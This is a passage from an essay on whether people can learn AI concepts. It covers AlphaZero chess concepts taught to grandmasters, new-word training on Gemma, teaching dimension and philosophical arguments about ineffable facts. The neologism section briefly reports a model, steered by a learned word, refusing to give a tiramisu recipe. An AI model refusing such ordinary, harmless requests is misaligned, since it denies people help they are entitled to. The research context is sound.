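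They looked for concepts that motivate plans. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with an inferior one from the same search. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ the activation after $t$ moves of the inferior one. The concept vector $v$ is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

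$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

So whatever $v$ measures is at least as strong throughout the preferred plan as in the inferior one. Keeping the sum small makes most of the numbers in $v$ zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the activation. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version needs a positive margin. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also added inferior continuations that branched off a few moves later, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

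To find advanced concepts, the researchers searched positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 Elo points ahead, enough to score about 61% against the other. Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

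The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. Passing this filter is evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, though human players might still have known it and rarely used it.

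The teachability stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts from AlphaZero, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss at the teachability stage to the rule for choosing a student that did not already know the concept, so many candidates may have failed for reasons unrelated to how hard they were to learn. But the few concepts that reached the grandmasters were chosen partly because they had been easy to teach, so success with them is little evidence about the others.

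The filter is also an imperfect guide to what people can learn, because the student was an earlier version of its teacher, with the same architecture and much of the same training. The reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder has much the same advantage. Some concepts that one version of AlphaZero easily learns from another may be very hard for a person, and people may be able to learn some concepts that the filter removed.

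All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts, so they had to learn from examples alone.

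| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles across all three phases, but only 12 to 16 counted towards each score. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

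Every participant improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If teaching had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, eight or more gains would occur about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the published counts imply one of at least 0.3 across concepts. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of some improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

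It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. The paper describes no control group of players who took both tests without the lesson, or who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, though it did compare the student networks with networks trained on random positions. The players' gain could come partly from priming, since a grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may simply look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with elite players, who search for unobvious ideas anyway.

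*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) uses a design that could separate these explanations. It compares human-only groups to groups in which people can pass on a strategy that came from an AI. Participants watch a demonstrator solve a problem, repeat the solution and then try the problem themselves. The researchers also compare how often people in each group describe the counterintuitive strategy in writing, which helps show whether they can state what they have learned as well as use it.

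The failures in the chess study are as ambiguous as the successes, because a bad result for one concept is weak evidence that people can't learn it. Five concepts showed no gain, and Schut and colleagues discuss an example of failed teaching in their preprint. Each concept had four test puzzles, so a player who had learned to solve 60% of such puzzles would still get no more than one right about 18% of the time. Schut and colleagues add that puzzles vary in difficulty and that players can overthink them.

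The concepts may also have been less alien than the filters suggest. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness let White later sacrifice the queen for long-term advantage. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The researchers say that the concept combined familiar ideas in a new way, but admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles illustrating it have in common. The grandmaster may have learned a new way to combine old concepts, whereas the lake owner would need to learn a distinction that they can't currently draw.

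Still, the study makes it plausible that experts can learn concepts from a machine before anyone can put them into words, which is encouraging for the lake AI. It doesn't show that people can learn every machine concept, or that non-experts could learn these ones. The researchers chose champions because they expected new chess concepts to be just within a champion's reach. The lake owner has never thought about microbes, and so is more like a chess beginner.

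### Teaching a language model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words and asked it to explain them. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers the model receives as input for the token. The model's behaviour therefore changed only when someone used the new word.

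For each concept, they used 2,100 training examples. An example consisted of a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and an answer that showed the concept. It also included one of the model's usual answers for contrast. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^{+}$ the answer that shows the concept, $y^{-}$ the usual answer, $p$ the model with the new embedding and $p_0$ the model before training. One part of the training objective is to minimise

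$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. This part falls when the new word raises the probability of $y^{+}$ by a larger factor than that of $y^{-}$. A second part rewards the model for making $y^{+}$ more probable in absolute terms, because otherwise it could succeed just by making $y^{-}$ very improbable.

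In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and then asked Gemma for synonyms. One suggestion, "lack", seemed to be a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate, larger model, where it cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a meaning for the models that people wouldn't guess.

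If the lake AI associated "calm" with the first regime in this way, it might ask the owner whether they wanted the lake calm. The owner would say yes, thinking of the waves.

Hewitt and colleagues then measured how well Gemma could describe seven words it had learned. They put a questionnaire about each word to Gemma, and a stronger model condensed the answers into one long description. In the test, the description took the place of the word in the prompt. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that the prompt closed:

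$$\frac{\text{score with the prompt} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}.$$

Answers were usually 42.9 sentences long, while the training examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The learned word closed 98% of that gap, which works out to an average of about two sentences. Across all seven concepts, the learned words closed 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83%, and the first synonyms Gemma offered 25%.

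Results varied widely around these averages. One word that taught Gemma to say "like" very often closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32%, and Gemma's synonyms for it ("solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single") closed between 1% and 5%. The researchers had started training from the embedding of "single", so Gemma was probably describing what remained of that word's meaning. A learner can evidently use a word correctly and still explain it badly. This may also have been true of the grandmasters, who found more of AlphaZero's moves but weren't scored on whether they could explain them.

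The high scores for long descriptions support the view that existing words are enough, at least for these concepts. But people had chosen the concepts, which included short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers, and English already had words for them. The test also measured whether Gemma, the model that had learned the new words, could follow the descriptions, and nobody in the experiment had to learn a concept they lacked.

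A few of the learned words stood for machine-defined concepts. "Likely" meant an answer to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded in 67% of cases with the learned word but only 28% when given five examples in the prompt. In an earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues taught another Gemma model a word using the answers that the model rated highest and lowest. Asked for extremely good answers in this sense, the model produced effusive prose that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. Asked for the opposite, it produced answers that it rated 3.2, including a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. A person could learn something about the model's standards from such outputs, but the researchers did not test how much.

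Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with ordinary instructions in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They taught another small model, Mistral 7B, one word for short answers and one for answers suited to schoolchildren. The first word closed 95.5% of the gap, against 94.8% for a plain English instruction. The second closed 69.2%, against 85.7%. The new words did little or no better than instructions where English already had a good description, as one would expect if they are mainly useful where English lacks one.

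Their results also suggest that such words may not combine easily. When Park and colleagues used both in the same prompt, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training on a wider range of prompts. An owner who wanted to say "brell, but with fewer weeds" would need the new word to keep its meaning in sentences the lessons had not covered.

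### What the examples leave open

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also reports that when someone asks Gemma for a single-sentence answer, it writes one sentence in its usual tone, whereas the learned word and "lack" both produced a clipped style. The researchers had meant the new word to stand for single-sentence answers, but their examples were also terse, and nothing in them showed which property mattered. "Lack" was a better description of what the model had learned than the researchers' own label.

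To teach a model a word for short answers, Park and colleagues asked for good examples under 50 words and bad examples of 400 to 450 words. Such examples fit a limit of 60, 100 or 300 words as well as the intended limit of 50. The model learned something like "brief", and its answers often ran past 50 words.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date. People expect it to be green because they find "green" the more natural concept, though the past emeralds alone don't justify that preference.

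The problem in Goodman's example could also arise in the lake lessons. Suppose all the records come from lakes in cool years. The owner could learn to sort them perfectly by a rule that matches the regimes in cool years but fails in hot ones. Neither the owner nor the AI would notice until a hot summer, when the owner's instructions would begin to mean something else.

W. V. Quine described a related difficulty in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "momentary stage of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. This matters less for clarifying questions than Goodman's case does, because if two meanings of "brell" applied to exactly the same lakes in all circumstances, the AI would do the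 same thing under either. The danger comes from meanings that fit every lesson equally well but give different answers when applied to a plan.

As with the interpretations of "the diamond is there", the alternatives are easy to count in a small case. Suppose a record of a lake has four yes-or-no features. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible records. A concept says yes or no to each of them, so there are

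$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

possible concepts. If the AI labels ten different records, six remain, and $2^6 = 64$ concepts agree with every label. For any one of the six, 32 of these concepts say yes and 32 say no. A learner who considered all of them equally plausible would know nothing about the next record, even after seeing more than half of the possibilities.

People can learn a concept from a few examples because they never consider most of the concepts that fit those examples. Learning theorists measure this effect by the teaching dimension, the number of well-chosen examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest concept among those the learner considers.

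| Concepts the learner considers | How many | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One particular feature is present | 4 | 1 |
| Every feature in some set is present | 16 | 4 |
| Any way of sorting the 16 records | 65,536 | 16 |

In the first row, a single lake that has only the relevant feature, labelled yes, eliminates the other three concepts. In the second row, suppose the concept is "features 1 and 2 are both present". A lake with only those two features, labelled yes, shows that the other features aren't required. A lake with every feature except feature 1, labelled no, shows that feature 1 is required, and a lake with every feature except feature 2, labelled no, shows that feature 2 is required. In the last row, the teacher has to label every record, because any unlabelled record could be a yes or a no.

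The teaching dimension assumes that the teacher knows which concepts the learner is considering. An AI might choose four examples that would be perfect if the owner were thinking about the second row, when the owner is actually thinking about the colour of the mud. The AI would have to watch the owner's mistakes and adjust, as a human tutor does. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, with players trying their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

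Teaching by example would be easier if the AI and its pupil learned in similar ways. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) gave people and small neural networks the same sorting task, with feedback after every attempt. Both tended to learn the dominant pattern before the finer distinctions. On average, the share of people using each of five strategies differed from the share of networks by only about 9 percentage points. An AI could therefore have some idea of what its pupil would conclude from a set of examples. But the owner would also tend to learn the dominant pattern first, and the regimes might be one of the finer distinctions. When people and networks in the study later improved on exceptions to the main rule, they also became somewhat worse at the rule.

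Before relying on the new word, the AI should test the owner on records that were not part of the lessons. The owner should probably sort them with more than the 85% accuracy that makes an answer to the lake question worth acting on. Someone whose true accuracy was exactly 85% would sort twenty new records without a mistake about 4% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly strong evidence that the owner was better than that. The chess study had only four test puzzles per concept. Even twenty would reveal nothing about hot summers if all twenty records came from cool years, so the AI should choose the ones on which the likeliest wrong concepts disagree with the right one. (Passing the test would show that the owner understood the question, though not that their answer reported what they had originally meant.)

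All of this assumes that the learner can consider the right concept. Suppose a lake is in the first regime when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present, and the owner can only form rules of the kind in the table's second row. Even if the AI labeled all 16 records and repeated the lesson many times, the owner would do no better than chance, because no rule of that kind sorts more than 8 of the 16 correctly.

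A missing feature can produce the same result. If the regimes differed only in a fifth feature that the records left out, identical records would appear under both names, and no rule could separate them. An instrument that recorded the fifth feature would solve that problem. The owner who can't form the rule, however, already has all the data and has to learn to think in terms of "exactly one of these". Most people can do that within minutes, but a rule that depended on 10,000 features at once might be much harder to learn.

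## Whether some concepts are beyond human understanding

An owner who cannot learn a rule that depends on 10,000 features may need more practice, or may have reached the limit of human understanding. Philosophers were arguing about whether such a limit exists long before anyone trained a neural network, usually using gods, angels or extraterrestrials as examples of superior minds. Experiments alone can't settle the question, because they can show that grandmasters learned a concept from AlphaZero but not that nobody could ever learn some other concept.

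*Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber, 2018) distinguishes two ways a fact can be ineffable. A *de facto* ineffable fact is one that people cannot state for practical reasons. For example, anyone could state the exact distance between any two grains of sand on Earth, but there are about $10^{24}$ grains, so nobody could state the complete fact that joins all these distances with "and". A *completely* ineffable fact is one that people could not think or state even with unlimited time and memory.

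To tell the two apart, Hofweber imagines a being that grasps the fact, speaks our language fluently and tries as hard as it can to explain the fact to us. If it would still fail, the fact is beyond us in principle. An AI that speaks English and tracks the lake's two regimes would be such a being, so the question is whether it could keep trying to explain them to the owner and never succeed.

### Arguments that nothing is beyond words

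In the 1970s, the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz proposed the principle of effability, which holds that every natural language can express every thought in some sentence. The principle draws on the fact that speakers can build sentences inside other sentences without limit, and that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A small vocabulary can therefore express an unlimited number of thoughts. When speakers can't find words for a thought, Katz attributes the failure to their use of the language rather than to the language itself.

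According to *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, nobody can prove effability, but a single counterexample would refute it, and every attempt to find one has failed. These failures are weaker evidence for effability than they seem, because critics have to state their counterexample in some language and so could never present a thought that no language can express. At most, they could find a thought that one language can express and another cannot.

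A more serious gap is that combining concepts produces no new basic concepts. An English sentence can express "the first regime" if it is a complicated combination of temperature, depth and chemistry. But if the concept is basic in the AI's ontology, the owner could never reach it by combining familiar concepts. Effability may also cover only the thoughts that people can have. In *You can say what you think*, Belleri (2014) defends the view that people can express the propositional thoughts they can entertain. That view could be right without helping the lake owner, who cannot yet entertain a thought about the regimes.

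The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and even simple machines can be universal. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal too, and that understanding is a kind of computation. On this view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools. He regards the idea that something might still be beyond our understanding as no better than a belief in the supernatural.

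A person could carry out the lake AI's calculations with pencil and paper. If classifying one lake took a billion additions and multiplications, at ten seconds each, the job would take about 317 years. The person would then write down "first regime" with no better idea of what it meant. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Deutsch could reply that understanding requires an explanation, not just a calculation. But the universality of computers concerns only calculation, so it doesn't establish that every distinction a machine computes has an explanation a person could follow.

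### Whether an untranslatable language makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) objects to the idea of minds whose concepts cannot be compared. He assumes that two people have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other. He then asks what could show that some behaviour was speech if none of it could be translated.

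To interpret strangers, we have to work out their meanings and beliefs together, and we can only begin by assuming that most of what they say is true. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", the friend probably uses "yawl" to mean "ketch". A wholly alien conceptual scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson argues that we don't understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true apart from our ability to translate them, so the idea of such a scheme has no clear content.

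Davidson considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. He replies that we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians correctly when they claimed to be translating. An AI that tells the owner in English about a distinction English lacks is in the Saturnians' position. But the owner would not have to rely on the AI's claim alone, because engineers could suppress the distinction in its world model and see whether its forecasts got worse.

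The argument is strongest against total failures of translation, and the lake involves only a local one. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple predicates with no match in another. He writes that we can make sense of such gaps against a background of generally successful translation. The owner and the AI have that background, since they agree about water, fish and sluices. Davidson also sets aside cases where translation works in only one direction. The lake is such a case, because the AI understands everything the owner says.

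He also argues that partial failures don't establish a difference in concepts either, because an interpreter could always describe the difference as one of belief. That is harder to accept in the lake example, because the owner has no mistaken belief about the regimes for the AI to correct.

### Minds less able than ours

Thomas Nagel thinks our inability to conceive of something does not show that it makes no sense. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he notes that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, a philosopher among them might argue, in Davidson's style, that nothing lies beyond what they can conceive, and would be wrong. Some higher form of mind could likewise understand things that we cannot. Those things could be true even if no such mind existed, just as relativity would still be true if everyone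 had a mental age of nine.

Hofweber describes an argument that compares people with honeybees. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but not that Greece has an economic crisis. If bees and people are at different points on a scale of what they can represent, it would be surprising if people were at the top.

Deutsch's view offers an answer to the bee example. A pocket calculator with fixed functions cannot run a chess program, but a basic computer with enough memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. If minds have a similar threshold, bees may be below it and people above it, and no mind could in principle understand more than people can. The nine-year-olds are harder for this view to explain because they have language and can follow rules. Deutsch would have to say that they lack only time, memory, interest or good explanations. Nagel's example assumes that they lack something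 else, so it illustrates an in-principle limit but does not prove that one exists.

Hofweber's evolutionary argument starts from the fact that human minds developed to deal with medium-sized objects that people could eat, use or avoid. They were under no pressure to represent all of reality. People's success in learning about electrons, which are nothing like fruit or predators, counts against the argument, but such successes are a biased sample because they exclude any part of reality that people could never represent.

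A better reason for doubt is that inquiry never seems to run into the ineffable. Hofweber remarks that nobody opens a door, sees something beyond all description and can only say "wow". To explain this, he imagines whole numbers that know only addition, subtraction and multiplication. These operations on whole numbers always give another whole number, so they would never suspect that there were fractions between them. Human concepts may be closed in the same way. If we can represent an event, we can usually represent its cause, so we never find a gap.

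Adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers only produces whole numbers. If ½ is included, the same operations can also produce ¼ and ¾, but not ⅓. Similarly, learning one new basic concept from an AI might help people understand many others, while some remain just as hard to understand as before.

Suppose the AI opens a sluice because the lake is tipping into the second regime. The owner can see the sluice open. If human concepts form a closed system, in which people can represent the causes of whatever they can represent, the owner should be able to represent the regime too. The owner might still be unable to, since Hofweber claims only that human concepts are closed in general, and "something in the AI's settings changed" might count as the cause. But a completely ineffable distinction that shaped an AI's visible actions would not be hidden in the way Hofweber describes.

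In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to that property. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. Introspection reveals consciousness but not how the brain produces it, and observing the brain reveals only its physical properties. People also form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe, for example by thinking of molecules as very small objects, but McGinn thinks that doing this with the brain would only lead to more physical properties.

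The last step is doubtful, because physicists now use concepts that are very unlike small objects. Daniel Dennett adds that animals with limited minds don't even understand the questions they can't answer, whereas people easily understand McGinn's question. The lake owner is in the same position as the animals, because the owner can't ask about the difference between the regimes. Hofweber also notes that McGinn's limit may prevent people from understanding an explanation but not from representing it.

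A more mathematical argument is that there seem to be more facts than sentences. A language with a finite vocabulary has only as many finite sentences as there are whole numbers. There are more real numbers than that, and each has its own fact, namely that it is a real number. Even if so, this gives no reason to think that an AI's concepts go beyond language, because a digital activation of 65,536 bits has a finite number of possible states, and there are enough strings of letters to give each state its own name.

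### What counts as every fact

Hofweber presents the case for ineffable facts but rejects it, because he thinks people have misunderstood what "every fact" means. If a child wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. "Something" here generalises over the ways of completing "she wants ..." rather than picking out an existing object. Hofweber thinks talk about facts works similarly, so that "people can express every fact" sums up a long series of claims, such as "people can express that snow is white" and "people can express that grass is green". Each claim comes from a sentence people already have, with names for any objects they need, so on his view all the claims are true and no fact is ineffable.

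This depends on how people use words such as "everything" and "that", and Hofweber considers it a largely empirical question that he has not settled. If facts instead form a domain that exists independently of how people talk, he thinks it is reasonable to believe that some are ineffable.

Hofweber's position also implies that superior aliens could not represent any fact that people cannot. They might have better technology, but any marks of theirs that nobody could translate even in principle would have no content. Critics will find this hard to believe, and it would not solve the AI's problem. Even if the AI's distinction has no content in Hofweber's sense, the AI may still choose between plans A and B because of it, and the lake will still end up in one regime or the other.

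### New words and new kinds of words

In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) asks whether there could be languages with resources of a completely different kind from ours. He calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional elements that make it structurally different, such as new categories of expression or new ways of combining them. A language that only had more nouns would not qualify. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a language without a word for the moon, in which people say that "it mooned", but IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* points out that even this language uses a familiar category, the verb.

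Eklund thinks alien languages are possible. *Alien Structure*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes his argument: it would be a miracle if every possible language were of a kind that people already know. This makes it unlikely that people know every kind of language, but it doesn't show that any existing AI has an alien language or that people couldn't learn one.

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, discusses three cases raised by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever:

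- An AI might use strange predicates, such as Goodman's "grue". They could be too odd for people to learn in practice, but they would still be predicates.
- It might build its sentences from categories other than names and predicates.
- Its nearest equivalent of a sentence might not be true or false at all, and might instead express a constraint on probabilities.

The lake belongs with the first case. "The lake is in the first regime" applies a new predicate to a familiar object, so Eklund would not call it alien. If human languages lacked some category of expression, we would have reason to expect some limit in principle on what humans can understand, but that would not explain why the owner couldn't learn this predicate. The AI's model of the lake might also contain stranger states that do not sort lakes into kinds. Translating such a state as "the first regime" would put it into a familiar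 category that it does not fit.

### Stating and understanding

People can refer to things they can't recognise. Hilary Putnam admitted he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he could use both words correctly because other people knew the difference. If Putnam had asked a gardener for an elm, the gardener would have planted one, but Putnam could not have checked that it was an elm.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, applies this kind of borrowing to superior minds. Suppose that angels have a word, "flurg", for something that no human language represents. People can stipulate that "F" refers to whatever the angels call "flurg". Eklund replies that "F" still doesn't represent the thing as the angels do, because the structure of their expression may match the structure of reality, while a bare label doesn't. Richardson answers that people could stipulate the structure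 too. For example, the letter A could display the structure of "Socrates is wise" if the crossbar stood for Socrates, the rest of the letter for being wise, and the join between them for his having that property. Richardson accepts that doing this for an alien expression may be hard or even impossible in practice.

Richardson concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can, but that people might lack a certain kind of understanding. Someone understands a sentence *indirectly* if they know, believe or perceive that it has a certain meaning. They understand it *directly* if hearing it makes them entertain or believe what it says. People might understand an alien language indirectly but lack the mental abilities to understand it directly. For example, a language might require its speakers to think in mental images, which someone without mental imagery could not do.

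The lake owner can borrow a word in this way. They can decide that "brell" means whatever the AI calls the first regime, and "keep the lake brell" is then an English instruction that the AI will understand and carry out. But the new word doesn't help the owner tell which regime they meant by "as it is", so their answer to "Do you want the lake to stay brell?" is still no better than a guess. Hofweber similarly concedes that a borrowed predicate might be enough to represent a property without being enough to understand it. So even if the philosophical case for effability succeeds completely, the AI may still have no useful question to ask.

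Answering a clarifying question probably doesn't require direct understanding in Richardson's sense. A blind gardener could learn enough about which flowers are red, and how visitors react to them, to have a firm preference about planting them. The AI needs the owner's answer to depend on the distinction in the right way, which requires the owner to connect the word with something they value.

### How long an explanation can be

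Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino (2019) compared speech in 17 languages. Languages spoken at more syllables a second tend to carry less information per syllable, and all the languages convey roughly 39 bits a second. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, so with an efficient code the owner could state it exactly in about 28 minutes of speech without having learned any concept from it.

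A billion-bit concept would take about 297 days to hear without a pause, and much longer to learn. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain only about two bits a second, or around a billion bits in a lifetime. By that rough estimate, learning the concept would take a lifetime.

| Amount of information | Time to hear it at 39 bits a second | Time to remember it at 2 bits a second |
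|---|---|---|
| 65,536 bits | 28 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1 billion bits | 297 days | 16 years |
| 100 billion bits | 81 years | 1,600 years |

These times assume that listeners never sleep. Diagrams could deliver the information faster, since the eye can send the brain far more than 39 bits a second, but people would not necessarily learn it faster.

By Hofweber's standard, even the last row is a practical limit, because he allows people unlimited time and memory. That idealisation suits his question, which is whether the human kind of mind is suited to representing all of reality, but it suits a clarifying question less well, because the person being asked has limited time to learn. If the lake will settle in six months, a 297-day lesson is as useless to this owner as an impossible one. If the lesson takes longer than any human life, no owner will ever complete it, though the barrier would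 still come from the length of their lives and not from the way they think.

It is also unclear how much memory Hofweber's idealisation can add before the result stops being a mind like ours. A person with a notebook is still human, but someone who consulted a library of 100 billion bits at every step might be more like the library's clerk.

A concept does not have to be exotic to need a billion bits. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no features determine a lake's regime, but in a completely patternless way. The only way to specify the regimes would be to list the answer for every combination of features, and there are

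$$2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

combinations. The owner could keep this list on a computer and sort any lake correctly in seconds. They would not understand the regimes, but neither would anyone else, because a patternless list has no explanation to understand. An AI could learn such a list only by seeing nearly every combination. An AI that learned to predict the regimes from a few thousand lakes must have relied on some pattern, so the concept probably has a much shorter description than the list.

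A short description may still be hard to follow. The AI would state it in terms it already knew, and the owner might need many lessons to learn them. How much explanation is needed therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Someone who had mastered both regimes would need only one bit to learn which one the AI was proposing to keep.

### Concepts that enter by definition

Mathematicians regularly acquire concepts that nobody had before, by defining them. Each new term is defined using older terms, which are defined using still older ones, down to a few basic notions such as set and membership. In theory, anyone could replace every new term with its definition. So, as Katz would expect, novelty alone doesn't prevent people from expressing a mathematical concept.

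Definitions also save time. Suppose there are 40 definitions and each uses the one before it twice. A student could learn them in 40 short lessons. If the student instead replaced every term with its definition, the last definition would contain the first basic term $2^{40}$ times, or about 1.1 trillion. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 35,000 years. Definitions cannot shorten the patternless list in this way, because it contains no repetition to abbreviate.

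Mathematicians who share the basic notions can define the rest, but in the lake example the owner and the AI may not share the notions that a definition of the regimes would start from. Someone can also have a complete definition of a concept without understanding it. Mathematics students can often recite a definition correctly long before they can tell what the concept is useful for or recognise it in an unfamiliar problem.

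Computers have taken this separation much further. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$ all have the same colour, but that this is impossible once 7,825 is included. A schoolchild can understand the result. The full computer proof, which another program checked, takes up about 200 terabytes, and reciting it at 39 bits a second would take roughly 1.3 million years.

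AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or follow its reasoning. If an AI writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, mathematicians still have to read it to check it.

People still need to check whether the statement in a formal proof means what mathematicians take it to mean. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean but accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". The statement is then easy to prove, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept the proof. A mathematician who reads the definition will notice the mistake at once, because they know what a prime is.

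If an AI defined a concept that nobody understood, people could check every symbol and still not notice that it was the wrong definition. The kernel could certify a result whose statement no human understood, as long as the proof followed the rules. Similarly, a program might one day prove that plan A will keep a mathematical model of the lake "brell". The owner could trust the proof completely and still not know whether they wanted the lake to be brell.

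## Whether the instruction settles what its speaker could not distinguish

In the lake example, plan A is worth 10 under one reading of "keep this lake as it is" and −30 under the other. Those figures rest on the assumption that one reading is right and the AI does not know which. But the owner had no concept of the regimes when they gave the instruction, so it is unclear what could have made either reading right. On a deflationary view, nothing did, so the AI has no answer to look for.

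### The case against a hidden intention

The owner could have meant the first regime and not the second only if they had some thought, habit or feeling that fit the first better. They have none, because they have never drawn the distinction and nothing they have noticed about the lake depends on it. The AI may therefore already know everything the owner intended, such as clear water and live fish. Its mistake was to treat the reading $R$ as a fact about the owner and give each regime a probability of one half, as though the owner had picked one without saying so. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to buy a carton of milk does not mean any particular carton, so the friend would learn nothing by phoning to ask which one.

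The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave this view a more general basis in 1945. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain his idea that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor any other fact determines whether it applies. In one of Waismann's examples, an animal looks and purrs like a cat but later grows gigantic or comes back from the dead. People could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing in their past use of "cat" makes either choice wrong.

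Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people know how to make it more precise, for instance by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They cannot do the same for "cat", because they don't know in advance which strange animals will turn up. Shapiro and Roberts also quote Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which caused little trouble until medicine made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of the three is the real mother.

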